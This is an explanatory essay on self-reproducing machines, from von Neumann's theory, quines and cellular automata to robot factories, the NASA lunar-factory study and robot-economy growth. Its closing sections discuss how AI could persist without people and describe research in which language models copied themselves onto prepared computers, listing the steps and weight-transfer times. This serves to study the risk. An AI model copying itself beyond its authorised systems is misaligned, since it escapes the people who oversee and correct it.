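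The old objection was right that the parent must contain a complete description of what it builds, but wrong that the offspring must lack one. Von Neumann kept part of the objection. He thought that machines below some minimum number of parts could make only simpler machines, while those above it could make machines as complicated as themselves or more so. He guessed that this minimum was in the millions.

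A machine might instead copy itself by examining its own parts, without a stored description. Von Neumann considered a tool that would search an object, list its parts and connections, and build another from the list. If the tool searched itself, it would come close to reproducing. He preferred a stored description because a simple chain of marks is much easier to copy than parts that connect in every direction. Later he added that probing a working machine may set off some of its parts and so change it, whereas a stored description stays still. He also suspected that self-inspection would lead to logical paradoxes. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (Cotler, Hongler and Hudcová, 2025) mentions small simulated replicators that work by self-inspection, so the method is possible at least in simple cases.

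### A program that prints itself

A short computer program can use a description twice in much the same way. Programmers call a program that prints its own text a quine, after the philosopher W. V. Quine. The obvious attempt is an instruction to print the whole program, but the text to be printed would then have to include that instruction, with the text inside it, and the regress would return. The following program, in the language Python, avoids this:

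```
a = 'print("a =", repr(a)); print(a)'
print("a =", repr(a)); print(a)
```

Line 1 stores text under the name `a`. The text is an exact copy of line 2 and contains no part of line 1.

Line 2 has two instructions, separated by a semicolon. The first reproduces line 1 by printing `a =` and then the stored text in quotation marks, which `repr` adds. The second reproduces line 2 by printing the stored text without quotation marks, so the output is identical to the program.

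The stored text corresponds to the description D, and line 2 corresponds to the machinery. Line 2 prints the text once in quotation marks, which passes on the description as the copier does, and once without them, which produces a new working line as the constructor does.

The program still relies on the Python interpreter, a far larger program, to carry out both instructions, and its output is only text until somebody runs it. Cotler and colleagues point out that quines in general produce a description of the copying mechanism but no new mechanism.

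### How changes are inherited

The same program shows which changes pass to the next generation. Python ignores anything after a `#` sign. If somebody adds `# x` to the end of line 2, the program still prints the original version, so the mark is lost, like the lizard's missing toe. If somebody adds `# x` to the end of the stored text, inside the quotation marks, the mark appears in both lines of the output and in every later generation.

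Von Neumann worked out the equivalent for his machine. He supposed that D also describes an extra device, F, which does some other job and plays no part in reproduction. A random change can then have different effects depending on where it falls:

| Where the change falls | Usual result |
|---|---|
| The working constructor, copier or controller | The machine can no longer fully reproduce |
| The part of D that describes those three | The machine builds an offspring that cannot reproduce |
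| The part of D that describes F | The offspring has an altered F, and passes it on |

The last row is ordinary heritable mutation, which allows a machine to have offspring more capable than itself. Von Neumann wanted self-reproduction to include this ability, partly to exclude growing crystals. According to *From Idea to Reality*, a history of early work on self-reproducing machines, the physicist Freeman Dyson thought later biology had tended to confirm the idea. Evolution can produce more complex organisms by modifying and extending the genetic instructions, without redesigning the basic biochemical machinery each time.

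Von Neumann's scheme proves that improvements can be inherited, but not that they will occur. In a classification described by Freitas and Merkle, the artificial-life researcher Tim Taylor places von Neumann's machine only midway on a scale of how many heritable variations a reproducer allows. Much of the tape describes the reproductive machinery, so many mutations would leave the offspring unable to reproduce.

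### The comparison with DNA

Biologists already had evidence in 1948 that genes are made of DNA, but James Watson and Francis Crick did not work out its structure until 1953, and it took longer still to learn how cells copy and use it. Cells turned out to have a similar division of labour:

| Von Neumann's machine | Nearest counterpart in a bacterium |
|---|---|
| Constructor | The machinery that makes proteins from genes, including the ribosomes |
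| Copier | The enzymes that replicate DNA |
| Controller | The controls that time replication and cell division |
| Description | DNA |

The copier corresponds to DNA replication, which gives the offspring its own set of instructions. Popular accounts sometimes match the copier with transcription, the step in which a cell copies a gene into RNA, but transcription is part of carrying out the instructions.

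The biologist Sydney Brenner argued that genes contain the plan for the builder, but not the builder itself. In a passage quoted in *Von Neumann and Natural Selection*, he says the genetic script contains "a description of the executive function, not the function itself". He was correcting the physicist Erwin Schrödinger, who had described chromosomes as both plan and builder in *What Is Life?* (1944). Some biologists had also expected the two to be the same thing. Taylor's classification reflects Brenner's distinction by counting a strand of DNA as an assisted reproducer, but a whole cell as one that directs its own reproduction.

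Living things also differ from von Neumann's machine. Von Neumann doubted that genes hold a complete description of the organism and thought they probably contain only general cues. A bacterium reproduces by dividing, so each daughter starts with working ribosomes and enzymes from its parent, while von Neumann's machine has to build all of its offspring's machinery from loose parts.

### What the proof assumes

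Von Neumann left a great deal to the reservoir. He wanted about a dozen kinds of part, each simple enough that the problem did not disappear into it. If the parts were as capable as living organisms, there would be nothing left to explain, and if they were single atoms, the designer would be lost in physics and chemistry. From the notes and memories of people who heard von Neumann lecture in June 1948, Burks reconstructed a list of eight:

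- four parts that produce, combine or block signals;
- a rigid girder;
- a "muscle" that shrinks to nothing when stimulated and then returns to its full length;
- a part that welds others together;
- a part that cuts them apart.

The constructor would wait for parts to drift against it and identify them by simple tests, such as whether a part contracts, as a muscle does, or transmits a signal, which a girder does not.

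Von Neumann's theory doesn't explain where parts such as girders and muscles come from. He admitted that by starting with ready-made parts he had "thrown half of the problem out the window", and that it might be the more important half. He also left out fuel and energy, though he considered adding a battery as another kind of part. The design has no means of self-repair, which *From Idea to Reality* notes would leave the machine very vulnerable to damage. The proof also assumes that parts are never bent, dirty or missing, as they would be in a real workshop.

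Of the five kinds of help, von Neumann's machine provides the instructions, the building and, through its controller, the decision to copy. The reservoir supplies the parts, the model assumes a supply of energy, and the machine needs no upkeep because nothing wears out. A human designer has to make the first machine, but none of its descendants needs one. This answers the objection that a machine cannot in principle hold the plan and equipment for another like itself, but it does not show that real machines can obtain the parts.

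### Machines on a grid

The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam suggested that von Neumann could treat the problem more exactly in a cellular automaton, a grid of squares, or cells, each of which is in one of a fixed number of states. At each time step all the cells change together, and one rule determines each cell's next state from its present state and those of its neighbours. A "machine" is a pattern of states. In von Neumann's version each cell has 29 possible states, and its neighbours are the four cells that share a side with it. His machine extends an arm into an empty area and sets the cells there one by one, following a tape that is itself a row of cells. He left the design unfinished in 1953, and Burks showed how to complete it. In 1968 the computer scientist Edgar Codd reduced the number of states to eight, although machines made of simpler cells can need many more of them. Tim Hutton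 worked out a complete version of Codd's machine in 2009, which occupied about 283 million cells.

An early estimate for von Neumann's machine and its tape was 200,000 cells, far more than the computers of the time could simulate. The first full implementation appeared in 1995 and used 32 cell states instead of von Neumann's 29. In 2008 William Buckley published a replicator that works under the original 29-state rules. Its machinery takes up 18,589 cells and its tape 294,844, so the tape is nearly 16 times as large as the machinery it describes. The replicator needs about 261 billion time steps to copy itself.

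Parts are even easier to obtain in the grid than in the reservoir, because an empty cell becomes a part by changing state. But movement is harder, because a pattern cannot slide across the grid as an object moves through space. Von Neumann thought that shifting a machine to a new position would be about as complicated as reproducing it.

Von Neumann's machine can also perform any computation, given enough tape, but a grid capable of general computation does not necessarily contain a reproducer. Cotler and colleagues showed this by designing a grid with a single row of cells, where small computing devices called heads move around. Each head leaves arrows in the cells it visits, and it stops permanently if it meets another head or a cell that another head has marked. A single head can still carry out any computation, including computing its own description. But heads cannot exchange information,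 and Cotler and colleagues proved that no active pattern can multiply without limit.

### When copying is too easy

On other grids, every pattern multiplies. Take a row of cells that are either on or off, with the rule that a cell will be on at the next tick if exactly one of its two neighbours is on now. Here is what happens to an arbitrary pattern over four ticks, with 1 for on and a dot for off:

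```
tick 0   ....11.1....
tick 1   ...111..1...
tick 2   ..11.111.1..
tick 3   .111.1.1..1.
tick 4   11.1....11.1
```

By tick 4 there are two separate copies of the original. Each "on" cell sends its influence one step to the left and one to the right, and influences that meet in the same cell cancel in pairs. After 2, 4, 8 or any other power of two ticks, all that remains is the original pattern shifted that many cells to the left and to the right. Larger patterns take longer to separate. At tick 12 there are four copies of this pattern, and the number of copies can grow without limit.

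Langton's *Self-Reproduction in Cellular Automata* (1984) gives a two-dimensional example in which one cell becomes five. He denies that the cell has reproduced itself, because the copying is due entirely to the rule, which applies everywhere on the grid.

Such cases are surprisingly hard to exclude. The mathematician Edward Moore proposed that a pattern is self-reproducing if, for any number, there is a time when at least that many separate copies exist. The pattern above meets this definition. It also passes von Neumann's test of heritable mutation, because switching on one more of its cells at the start produces the same change in all the copies.

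To exclude trivial cases, Burks required a self-reproducing machine to be capable of general computation, and others required universal construction, the ability to build whatever a description specifies. Langton objected that these conditions also exclude every known organism, because nobody has shown that any organism is a universal constructor, and the first self-copying molecules almost certainly were not.

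### Interpreting as well as copying

Langton took his own condition for self-reproduction from von Neumann's design. A pattern must contain stored information and use it in two ways, as instructions to carry out and as data to copy. It must also direct at least most of the copying itself. The row of ones and dots doesn't meet this condition because it contains no instructions.

Langton designed a pattern of only 86 cells to show that a machine can meet this condition without being huge. The pattern is a square loop with a short arm at one corner, and a sequence of signals circulates inside it. Six of the signals each make the arm one cell longer, and two more make it turn left. Where the arm leaves the loop, each signal splits into two copies. One continues around the loop, and the other travels down the arm and takes effect at the end. Each circuit of the signals builds one side and one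 corner, so after four circuits the arm closes into a second loop. The connection between the loops then breaks, and the new loop keeps its own circulating copy of the signals.

Langton's loop has far fewer parts than the millions that von Neumann guessed were necessary, but von Neumann had also said that the number would depend on how the parts were defined. Langton made the parts do more. He began with Codd's eight-state grid, in which an arm needs two signals to grow by one cell, and rewrote the rules so that one signal was enough. This moved some of the work from the pattern to the rules. The loop still directs its own copying, but under rules that Langton had designed to suit it. It can also build only more loops, whereas von Neumann's machine can build a great variety of other machines.

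Some replicators also seem to have no stored description. Jason Lohn and James Reggia started with a block of four components and had a computer search for rules that would make it multiply. The search tried many sets of rules, kept the more promising ones and varied them, usually for about 150 rounds. The resulting replicators moved around and left copies behind them. They had several interacting parts, yet Scientific American reports that they had nothing identifiable as a genome. They would fail Langton's condition, although the earliest reproducers on Earth may have been more like them than like his loop. His condition is better as a sign that a pattern does much of its own copying than as a definition of reproduction.

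### A matter of degree

Adams and Lipson (2009), in *A Universal Framework for Analysis of Self-Replication Phenomena*, give up the search for a dividing line. They measure how much the presence of a thing now increases the amount of similar things later. In simplified form, the measure is

R(t) = log [N₁(t) / N₀(t)]

where N₁(t) is the amount present at time t if the thing is there at the start, and N₀(t) is the amount if it is not. A result of 0 means that the thing makes no difference, and a higher number means that it leads to more of its kind. Whoever uses the measure has to decide how similar two things must be to count as the same.

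Suppose that one new copy of a pattern appears every hour by chance, and that placing one at the start leads to five extra copies and then no more. After 10 hours there are 15 copies instead of 10, and R is the natural log of 1.5, or about 0.41. After 1,000 hours there are 1,005 instead of 1,000, and R has fallen to 0.005. Now suppose that every copy doubles each hour, including those that appear by chance. After 10 hours there are 2,047 copies instead of 1,023, and R is about 0.69 and stays there. Adams and Lipson hope that trivial replicators will often resemble the first case, where R falls towards zero. Both cases include chance arrivals because the ratio has no finite value if N₀ is zero.

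How well something replicates also depends on its surroundings. Snowshoe hares replicate well in a northern forest, poorly in a desert and not at all in deep space. The copies can be made by any route. Adams and Lipson imagine a robot of type A that can build only robots of type B. The robot builds two Bs and converts one into a type C, which then converts the remaining B into an A. There are now two robots of type A, though no robot has directly built another of its own type.

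The measure does not depend on how a system is reproduced, which makes it useful for comparing very different systems, but it also does not show how much of the work the system did itself. Adams and Lipson say they are not concerned with whether a robot or its environment was "really" responsible, and they acknowledge the problem of a factory that automatically duplicates anything placed inside it. A sheet of paper in such a factory could score the same as a robot that builds other robots, if both doubled at the same rate.

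## Has anyone built a machine that makes another of itself?

Several machines have made working copies of themselves since the 1950s, but none has made everything that went into the copy. How much each demonstration proves depends on how much work people had already put into the parts. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982), the report of a NASA summer study, mentions the extreme case of a robot that can copy itself in a single movement because it only has to push a fuse into a second, otherwise complete robot.

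### Wooden blocks and model trains

The British geneticist Lionel Penrose wanted to know how simple the first self-reproducing things on Earth might have been. In 1957 he described a device made of two kinds of wooden block, A and B, which can hook together either as A-B or as B-A. *From Idea to Reality* explains how it works:

1. Somebody puts loose blocks in a low channel, where they cannot pass one another, and shakes it from side to side. The blocks collide but never link.
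2. Somebody adds one linked A-B pair as a seed and shakes the channel again.
3. Blocks that bump into the seed turn to the angle at which they can hook together, and they form more A-B pairs.

A B-A seed produces only B-A pairs. The blocks pass Godfrey-Smith's causal test for replication because the parent determines the offspring's type. But there are only two types to inherit, Penrose had carved the whole mechanism into the blocks, and the person shaking the channel supplied the energy. Inspired by how DNA is copied, Penrose later built longer chains with hooks and release mechanisms. He regarded them as actual self-reproducing machines rather than models.

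Homer Jacobson, a chemist at Brooklyn College, used a model railway to build a machine that could make another of itself. His "organism" was a pair of cars on a siding. The A car held the instructions, and the B car could sense passing cars and switch the points. Loose A and B cars circled the main track. When an A car came past, the pair diverted it into the next siding, then did the same with a B car, which completed a second pair.

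Every loose A car already carried the full instructions, so the parent did not have to copy them. Jacobson sketched a version in which the parent would copy its instructions and another in which the trains would lay their own track, but he built neither. He acknowledged that living things are complex assemblies of simple parts, while his models were "simple assemblies of complex parts". He suggested rating such models by an "elegance factor", which would rise as the parts and the surroundings became simpler.

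### Robots made of modules

*Self-reproducing machines* (2005), by Victor Zykov and colleagues at Cornell University, describes a robot made of four identical cubes that built a copy of itself from cubes supplied to it. Each cube is about 10 cm wide, can swivel along a diagonal cut and has electromagnets on its faces, so a tower of cubes can bend over, pick up another cube and put it down elsewhere. The tower began by setting its own top cube on the table as the base of a second tower, then added cubes from fixed supply points. A tower can't reach over another of the same height, so the new one bent down to help complete itself. The whole process took about two and a half minutes.

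This robot even satisfies Griesemer's requirement of material overlap, since part of the parent goes into the offspring. But the cubes came with motors, magnets, processors and the complete program for replication, the table supplied the power, and the parent contributed their arrangement. Freitas and Merkle report working replicators based on LEGO, which also depend on manufactured components.

*Robot Metabolism* (Philippe Wyder and colleagues at Columbia University, 2025) describes robots that grow and repair themselves rather than reproduce. They are made of bars that lengthen and shorten, with magnets at the ends. Loose bars can crawl towards each other, join into flat shapes and fold up into three-dimensional ones. One robot, a tetrahedron, picked up an extra bar and used it like a walking stick, which made it about two-thirds faster downhill. Robots could also replace failed bars. The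 same abilities would be useful to a machine that had to look after its offspring. "Metabolism" is a loose term here, because an animal breaks its food down into small molecules and builds its own tissues from them, whereas these robots add ready-made bars that already contain a motor, a battery and electronics.

### A printer that prints printer parts

Adrian Bowyer, an engineer at the University of Bath, started the RepRap project in 2005 to work on making the components, which the cube robots did not do. RepRap is a freely available design for a 3D printer that prints plastic parts for more printers. The first model, Darwin, could print roughly half of its own parts by number, not counting nuts, bolts and other fasteners. That share depends heavily on how the parts are counted. Including the fasteners would lower it, and a plastic bracket counts for as much as a motor.

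The owner of a RepRap printer has to buy the motors, metal rods and circuit boards and put the machine together. In May 2008, within minutes of being completed, the first copy began printing a part for a third machine. Rhys Jones and colleagues estimated in *RepRap – the Replicating Rapid Prototyper* (2011) that about 4,500 machines existed after two and a half years. If they had all descended from one printer, that would be about 12 doublings, or one every two and a half months.

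RepRap builds nothing by itself, but it spread much further than the cube robots because people wanted printers and were willing to do the rest of the work. The Cavendish banana also spread because people wanted it and were willing to propagate it.

### Frog cells that gather more frog cells

In *Kinematic self-replication in reconfigurable organisms* (2021), Sam Kriegman and colleagues used living cells instead of manufactured parts. They took cells from frog embryos and let them form balls of about 3,000 cells. The balls grow tiny beating hairs on the outside and swim. In a dish scattered with tens of thousands of loose frog cells, the balls push the loose cells into piles, and a large enough pile develops into a new swimming ball over several days.

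Round assemblies reproduced this way for two generations at most. The researchers then used a computer simulation to search for a better shape and found one that was roughly C-shaped. C-shaped assemblies gather cells more effectively and reproduced for up to four generations. The researchers had to cut this shape by hand, and the offspring were round, so they did not inherit the improvement.

The researchers also provided fresh loose cells for each generation. These cells contain the whole frog genome and grow their own hairs, so they are far more sophisticated than Jacobson's railway cars, and the parent only pushes them together. The experiment does show that living tissue can reproduce by gathering parts, as von Neumann imagined machines doing in a reservoir of spare components.

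### Robots in robot factories

Industrial robots have long helped build other robots, and makers of humanoids now advertise the idea. The Chinese company UBTech started production at a plant in Liuzhou in September 2026. According to Gasgoo's *One Unit Rolls Off Every 10 Minutes* (2026), the plant can make 10,000 humanoids a year, and UBTech's own humanoids work there alongside human staff. The humanoids stack and unstack pallets, and load and carry goods. 曹 (2026), in *Weltweit erste intelligente Fabrik für humanoide Roboter nimmt die Produktion auf*, lists robot arms, power-assisted lifting devices, driverless vehicles and rotating workbenches among the other equipment for final assembly. On these accounts, the humanoids mostly move materials, while other machines and people assemble the new robots.

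The American company Figure has a similar plant. Figure's *BotQ* puts the first production line's capacity at up to 12,000 humanoids a year. Figure has since delivered more than 350 of its third-generation robots and raised output from one a day to one an hour in under 120 days. heise's *Figure AI builds BotQ factory for mass production of humanoid robots* describes both automated and manual work, and reports that Figure hoped to use its own humanoids there for repetitive tasks, perhaps as early as 2025. High output is weak evidence that robots are building robots, because people could be doing any share of the work.

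Humanoid robots can also still do only limited work. In *China's humanoid robots aren't smart enough to take your job* (2026), industry executives say the machines struggle with tasks that require intuition or a departure from programmed routines. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (2026), a report for the research group Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière find that customers mostly buy humanoids for research or marketing rather than productive work.

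Better robots could do more of the assembly, and von Neumann's theory does not rule out robots doing all of it. Even then, the factory would be like the tower of cubes on a larger scale, because it would need motors, chips and gearboxes from other factories.

### Closure and vitamins

Engineers describe this dependence in terms of closure, the share of a system's parts, materials, energy and instructions that the system can supply for itself. Freitas and Merkle give a simple test for parts. Imagine taking a factory and all its machines to pieces. If the factory could not have made every piece, it lacks full parts closure. They divide closure more generally into three kinds:

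- **Matter closure:** the system can obtain and shape all the material in its own structure.
- **Energy closure:** it can generate enough power, in the right forms, for its own construction.
- **Information closure:** it can direct all the work without outside control.

A system with full closure still takes in matter and energy, as a plant does, but it gathers them locally for itself.

Engineers call the parts that a nearly closed system must import "vitamins", because the human body likewise builds almost all of itself but must get vitamin C from food. A vitamin part is typically light and hard to make, such as a ball bearing, a precision instrument or a microchip.

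Chips are at the top of the list because it takes tons of equipment to make ounces of them. Freitas and Merkle give the example of a machine that weighs about 35,000 times as much as the chips it contains. If it made one chip a minute, it would take 24 days to produce its own weight in chips, and it would still lack the other parts for a second machine. The share of its own mass that a system can produce can therefore make it look more independent than it is. A robot that makes 99.9% of its own weight still can't produce a working copy by itself if the missing 0.1% is its processor.

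Closure is easier to reach with a group of machines than with one. A lathe can cut some of the parts of another lathe, while a workshop with about a dozen kinds of machine tool can make nearly all its own parts if machinists direct the cutting and assemble the results. In 1957, the computer pioneer Konrad Zuse wanted to find the smallest set of machines that could copy all its members and then grow into a complete industrial plant. He called this set a "technical germ-cell". His proposal resembles Butler's view that the parent of a steam engine is a society of machines, except that Zuse wanted to leave out the people.

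A factory that makes nearly all the parts of its product may still make none of its own parts, and so have no closure with respect to itself. Ford's River Rouge works near Detroit, which the company began building in 1918, used iron ore, limestone and coal from Ford's own mines and quarries, and made its own steel, glass, tyres and engines. This was close to full closure for cars, but it did not require the works to make any of the parts of another car plant.

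The largest candidate is a whole economy. Friedman, quoted by Freitas and Merkle, regards US factories as proof that full closure is possible, because together they can make more factories. Critics object that this economy includes people, who also have to reproduce. Freitas and Merkle reply that medicine might one day let the same people live indefinitely, and that a system which makes all of its own structure is self-replicating even if people control it. The second reply is reasonable as a definition, but a system that people control is not an example of reproduction without human help. The economy proves that matter and energy closure are possible, but not that machines can achieve them unaided.

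### NASA's lunar factory

The most detailed attempt to design a closed system came from a summer study that NASA and the American Society for Engineering Education held in 1980. The participants wanted a factory that could expand on the Moon without the expense and danger of sending workers. Edward Moore had proposed similar machines for seashores in 1956. His "artificial living plants" would extract materials from air, water and soil, copy themselves and provide a harvest for people. He thought five to ten years and $50–70 million might be enough to develop them.

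The NASA design starts with a 100-ton "seed" that lands on the Moon and unpacks itself. As Freitas and Merkle describe it, the work would proceed as follows:

1. Robots put up a temporary solar array and a set of radio beacons for navigation.
2. Mining robots level the ground, and paving robots use concentrated sunlight to melt lunar soil into a floor of basalt slabs.
3. Other robots move the control centre onto this platform and build a roof of solar cells. The seed is now a disc 120 metres across that needs 1.7 megawatts of power. Setting it up takes a year.
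4. Mining robots dig soil from a ring-shaped pit around the factory. A chemical plant separates the soil into useful elements, a fabrication plant makes parts, and an assembly plant turns the parts into machines.
5. The factory enlarges itself, builds another seed or makes goods for people.

With one doubling a year, ten years would bring roughly a thousandfold growth and about 2 gigawatts of generating capacity.

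Earlier studies had concluded that a lunar factory could get 90 to 96% of its mass from the Moon. The NASA team aimed for 100% closure, meaning that the factory would supply all its own materials, parts and energy. The team listed the chemical elements that the factory needed, compared them with the composition of lunar soil, and changed the design to avoid many of the rare ones. Freitas (1981) had already presented a quantitative analysis of this kind. Chlorine was a problem because the factory needed it to process aluminium and lunar soil contains very little. The seed included a 7-ton plant for making chips, although the designers recognised that it might be more practical to send chips from Earth.

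Besides finding the right elements, a factory has to be able to make every part, make enough of each, and make them fast enough. The team proposed checking these three conditions in turn and adding a machine wherever there was a gap. But each new machine has parts of its own, which may create further gaps. *Are self replicating machines feasible* notes that a factory must also make the tools that make its components. Each component needs its own set of processes, so the designer has to standardise parts as far as possible.

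The NASA team argued only that closure was plausible, and acknowledged that a rigorous demonstration would need a list of every screw, spring and washer in the seed. It assumed the 100-ton mass and the one-year copying time, partly because they fitted NASA's expected launch capacity and resembled figures in earlier studies. It also did not require full information closure. Workers on Earth could have controlled the robots, in which case the factory would have reproduced its structure while people still supplied much of the direction.

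NASA never built the factory. Later planners have suggested starting with less. In one scenario, rockets deliver 12 tonnes of equipment over about 20 years. People operate it remotely at first, and the machinery gradually makes more of what it needs. It grows to 156 tonnes, including 60 humanoid robots, and can then expand without imports.

### What a few per cent of imports does to growth

The last few per cent of closure matter because the imports needed grow with the number of copies. If a 1,000 kg machine makes 95% of its own mass, each copy needs 50 kg of imports. Ten doublings turn one machine into 1,024, and the 1,023 new machines need 1,023 × 50 kg of imports, or about 51 tonnes. About half of that is for the tenth doubling.

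The imports must therefore double as fast as the machines. If they don't, growth changes from exponential to linear. The most copies that a fixed supply allows each year is

copies per year = I / [m × (1 − c)]

where I is the mass of imports per year, m is the mass of one machine and c is the share that it makes for itself. A supply of 5 tonnes a year allows 5,000 / 50 = 100 copies. The following table compares the two cases for machines that could otherwise double every year, assuming that nobody saves unused imports for later.

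| Year | Machines with unlimited imports | Imports that this growth needs during the year | Machines with 5 tonnes of imports a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.05 tonnes | 2 |
| 5 | 32 | 0.8 tonnes | 32 |
| 7 | 128 | 3.2 tonnes | 128 |
| 8 | 256 | 6.4 tonnes | 228 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 25.6 tonnes | 428 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 26,214 tonnes | 1,428 |

The limit has no effect for seven years, so an observer could easily mistake the machines for fully self-sufficient ones. Storing the unused imports would allow two more doublings before the shortage began. Raising closure from 95% to 99% would cut the imports to 10 kg per copy and allow 500 copies a year instead of 100, but growth would still become linear.

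Wear makes the limit stricter. If every machine lasts 20 years and imports allow 100 new ones a year, the population can never exceed 100 × 20 = 2,000. At that size, all the imports go into replacing worn-out machines.

The same calculation shows why the NASA team wanted 100% closure. A thousandfold expansion of its 100-ton seed would require about 4,100 tons of cargo from Earth at 96% closure and about 10,200 tons at 90%. Even the smaller amount is 41 times the mass of the seed. But 96% is excellent for a project that stops after a few copies, because it cuts the cargo for each copy by a factor of 25.

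### What AI would need if there were no people

An AI system can spread for a while by copying software onto existing computers, but this uses up a stock of machines that people made and still maintain. If everyone disappeared, the AI would have to replace the machines as well as the software.

Electricity would probably be the first difficulty. Gas and coal plants need regular fuel, and a grid needs operators and repair crews. A data centre with its own solar panels and batteries could last longer, though both wear out. Nuclear plants run for long periods without refuelling, but they have large staffs to operate and maintain them.

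Computers also need frequent attention. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training on about 16,000 AI chips, or about one every three hours. Meta attributed about 78% of them to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. Software handled most of the restarts, but it can't replace a broken chip or a leaking pipe. If 5% of a data centre's working chips failed each year and none were replaced, half would still work after about 13 and a half years. Pumps, fans and power equipment might well fail earlier.

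Robots could do the repairs if they were capable enough and had spare parts. A large store of parts might keep a small AI system running for decades, though this would be persistence rather than reproduction. To keep the system running indefinitely, the robots would have to make new chips and new robots.

Closure is hardest to achieve in chipmaking. The most advanced chips depend on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML sells. Each machine weighs about 180 tonnes and has more than 100,000 parts. It outweighs NASA's entire seed factory, including the 7-ton chip plant, and performs only one stage in making a chip. Its mirrors, lasers and control systems come from specialised companies with suppliers of their own.

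The materials come from mines. Growing pure silicon crystals, for example, requires crucibles of very pure quartz, and much of that quartz comes from around Spruce Pine in North Carolina, where Hurricane Helene halted mining in 2024. Copper for cables, lithium for batteries and rare earths for motors come from other places, so an independent AI would also need ships, lorries, ports and refineries, as well as the factories that make them.

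An AI might manage with less by using older kinds of chip that need simpler equipment, although it would then need more chips and electricity for the same work. It could also redesign robots to use fewer materials, as the NASA team did with its factory. Nobody has shown how small a closed economy with computers could be. The only working example is the human economy, and AI currently depends on it completely.

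### How fast could a robot economy double?

If machines could run such an economy, their numbers might grow quickly. Moore argued in 1956 that the most important property of a self-reproducing machine would be its reproduction time. He thought the machines would be worth the investment only if their number doubled faster than money at compound interest, which takes about ten years to double at 7%.

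Most published estimates are much shorter than that. Workshops at the Space Studies Institute in 1978–1980 considered partially self-replicating lunar factories of 15 to 107 tons that would double in 90 days, according to Freitas and Merkle. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, published a more recent set of estimates for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI. They expect three stages:

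1. AI directs human workers, which could raise physical output tenfold within a few years.
2. Robots replace the workers. With present-day physical technology and full automation of mental work, robots and their factories could copy themselves about once a year.
3. Very small machines build things with atomic precision and could eventually copy themselves in days or weeks.

Davidson and MacAskill, in *When will AI transform the physical world?*, discuss the case for weekly doubling times and the limits that natural resources might impose. Sixteen doublings would turn 16,000 robots into about a billion, which would take 16 years if the number doubled every year and 16 weeks if it doubled every week. If each robot weighed 100 kg, ten further doublings would require more than 50 years of steel production at the current global rate. Weekly doubling could therefore continue only briefly unless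 mining and refining grew at the same rate.

Animals are part of the case for very fast doubling. A female fruit fly can lay several hundred eggs, and in warm conditions an egg becomes an adult in about ten days. If each pair left 100 surviving offspring every two weeks, the population would grow 50-fold in that time, doubling about every two and a half days. Flies show that a complicated, mobile object with sensors and a brain can reproduce this fast.

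Critics reply that larger and more complex animals generally breed more slowly. A robot the size of a fly could not do a factory worker's job, and it is unclear how millions of them could combine into something that could. Flies also have a good supply of ready-made parts, because they eat sugars and proteins that other organisms have made. Some duckweeds, tiny floating plants, weaken this second objection because they double in about two days using only light, air, water and dissolved minerals. The harder question is whether engineers can make machines that work like duckweed. Freitas and Merkle calculate that a molecular manipulator arm of about 4 million atoms, which exists only as a design, could process its own mass in roughly 4 seconds.

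Evidence from existing factories suggests slower growth. Denain and Rivière estimate that companies made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025 and that output was doubling every six months. They doubt this pace is a reliable guide, since production began from almost nothing. Output of robotic arms, which companies have made for much longer, was doubling only about every eight years. These figures measure how fast people increase production, rather than how fast robots copy themselves, but they help identify what would slow that copying.

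One constraint on humanoid production is the time it takes to build new factories, which can be as little as six to nine months in China but is two years or more in most Western countries. Another is the supply of precision reducers, the gearboxes that convert a motor's fast, weak rotation into slow, strong movement at a joint. A humanoid has 20 to 40 of them. Denain and Rivière's basic design needs six of the planetary type, and the world makes about 3 million of those a year, enough for at most 500,000 robots even if every one went into a humanoid. Denain and Rivière think that reducer output could grow 10 to 30 times under intense demand, and that annual production of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids by the end of 2030 is clearly achievable if demand surges at the end of 2027. They assume that people still run the factories, and they expect capable robots to speed up production after the first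 few waves.

Chips are a more serious obstacle to robots that must build everything themselves. Advanced chips need clean rooms, nanometre precision and a far longer chain of suppliers than reducers, which need only micrometre precision and no clean rooms. A robot economy that doubled every year would eventually need its chip factories, and the factories that equip them, to double every year too. Otherwise it would run into the import limit, like the machines in the table.

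Supporters of rapid growth can answer that chips are light, that the world already makes a great many, and that AI might find easier ways to make them. These are good reasons to think that robots could multiply quickly while people still run the chip factories. The argument is weaker for robots without people, which would have to complete the whole supply chain before their stock of chips ran out.

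## Can AI models copy themselves onto other computers?

Copying software onto existing computers is far easier than building new ones. Malicious programs called worms have copied themselves from one computer to another without human help for decades. In 2017, the WannaCry worm encrypted hundreds of thousands of systems within days (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026, *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*). But WannaCry could only repeat steps that its makers had written in advance. Since 2024, researchers have tested whether a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can figure out on its own how to set up a working copy of itself on another computer. Several models have succeeded, but only on machines that researchers had prepared.

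### What a working copy needs

The core of a language model is its weights, the numbers that it learned in training. They sit in ordinary files, and whoever has the files and suitable hardware can run the model. To act on a computer, the model also needs agent software, a program around it that gives it tools, memory and tasks. A working copy therefore takes several steps:

1. Get access to a second computer with enough memory and suitable chips.
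2. Move the weights there, or download them from a public site.
3. Install the supporting programs and start the model.
4. Start the agent software and connect it to the model.
5. Keep the computer powered, paid for and in working order.

The difficulty of copying a model depends heavily on its size. The size of a weights file is roughly the number of weights, or parameters, multiplied by the number of bytes each one takes up. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) used a model with 122 billion parameters, whose files took up about 119 gigabytes. Some of the largest models may have more than 5 trillion parameters, according to *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026). In *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, Saxton (2026) ran a 1-billion-parameter model on a cheap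 home computer. The transfer times below assume a connection of one gigabit per second, and the last row assumes one byte per parameter.

| Parameters | Size of files | Time to transfer | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.77 GB | 6 seconds | A home computer with 4 GB of memory |
| 122 billion | 119 GB | 16 minutes | Two data-centre graphics chips (GPUs) with 80 GB each |
| 5 trillion | 5,000 GB | 11 hours | At least 63 such GPUs, just to hold the weights |

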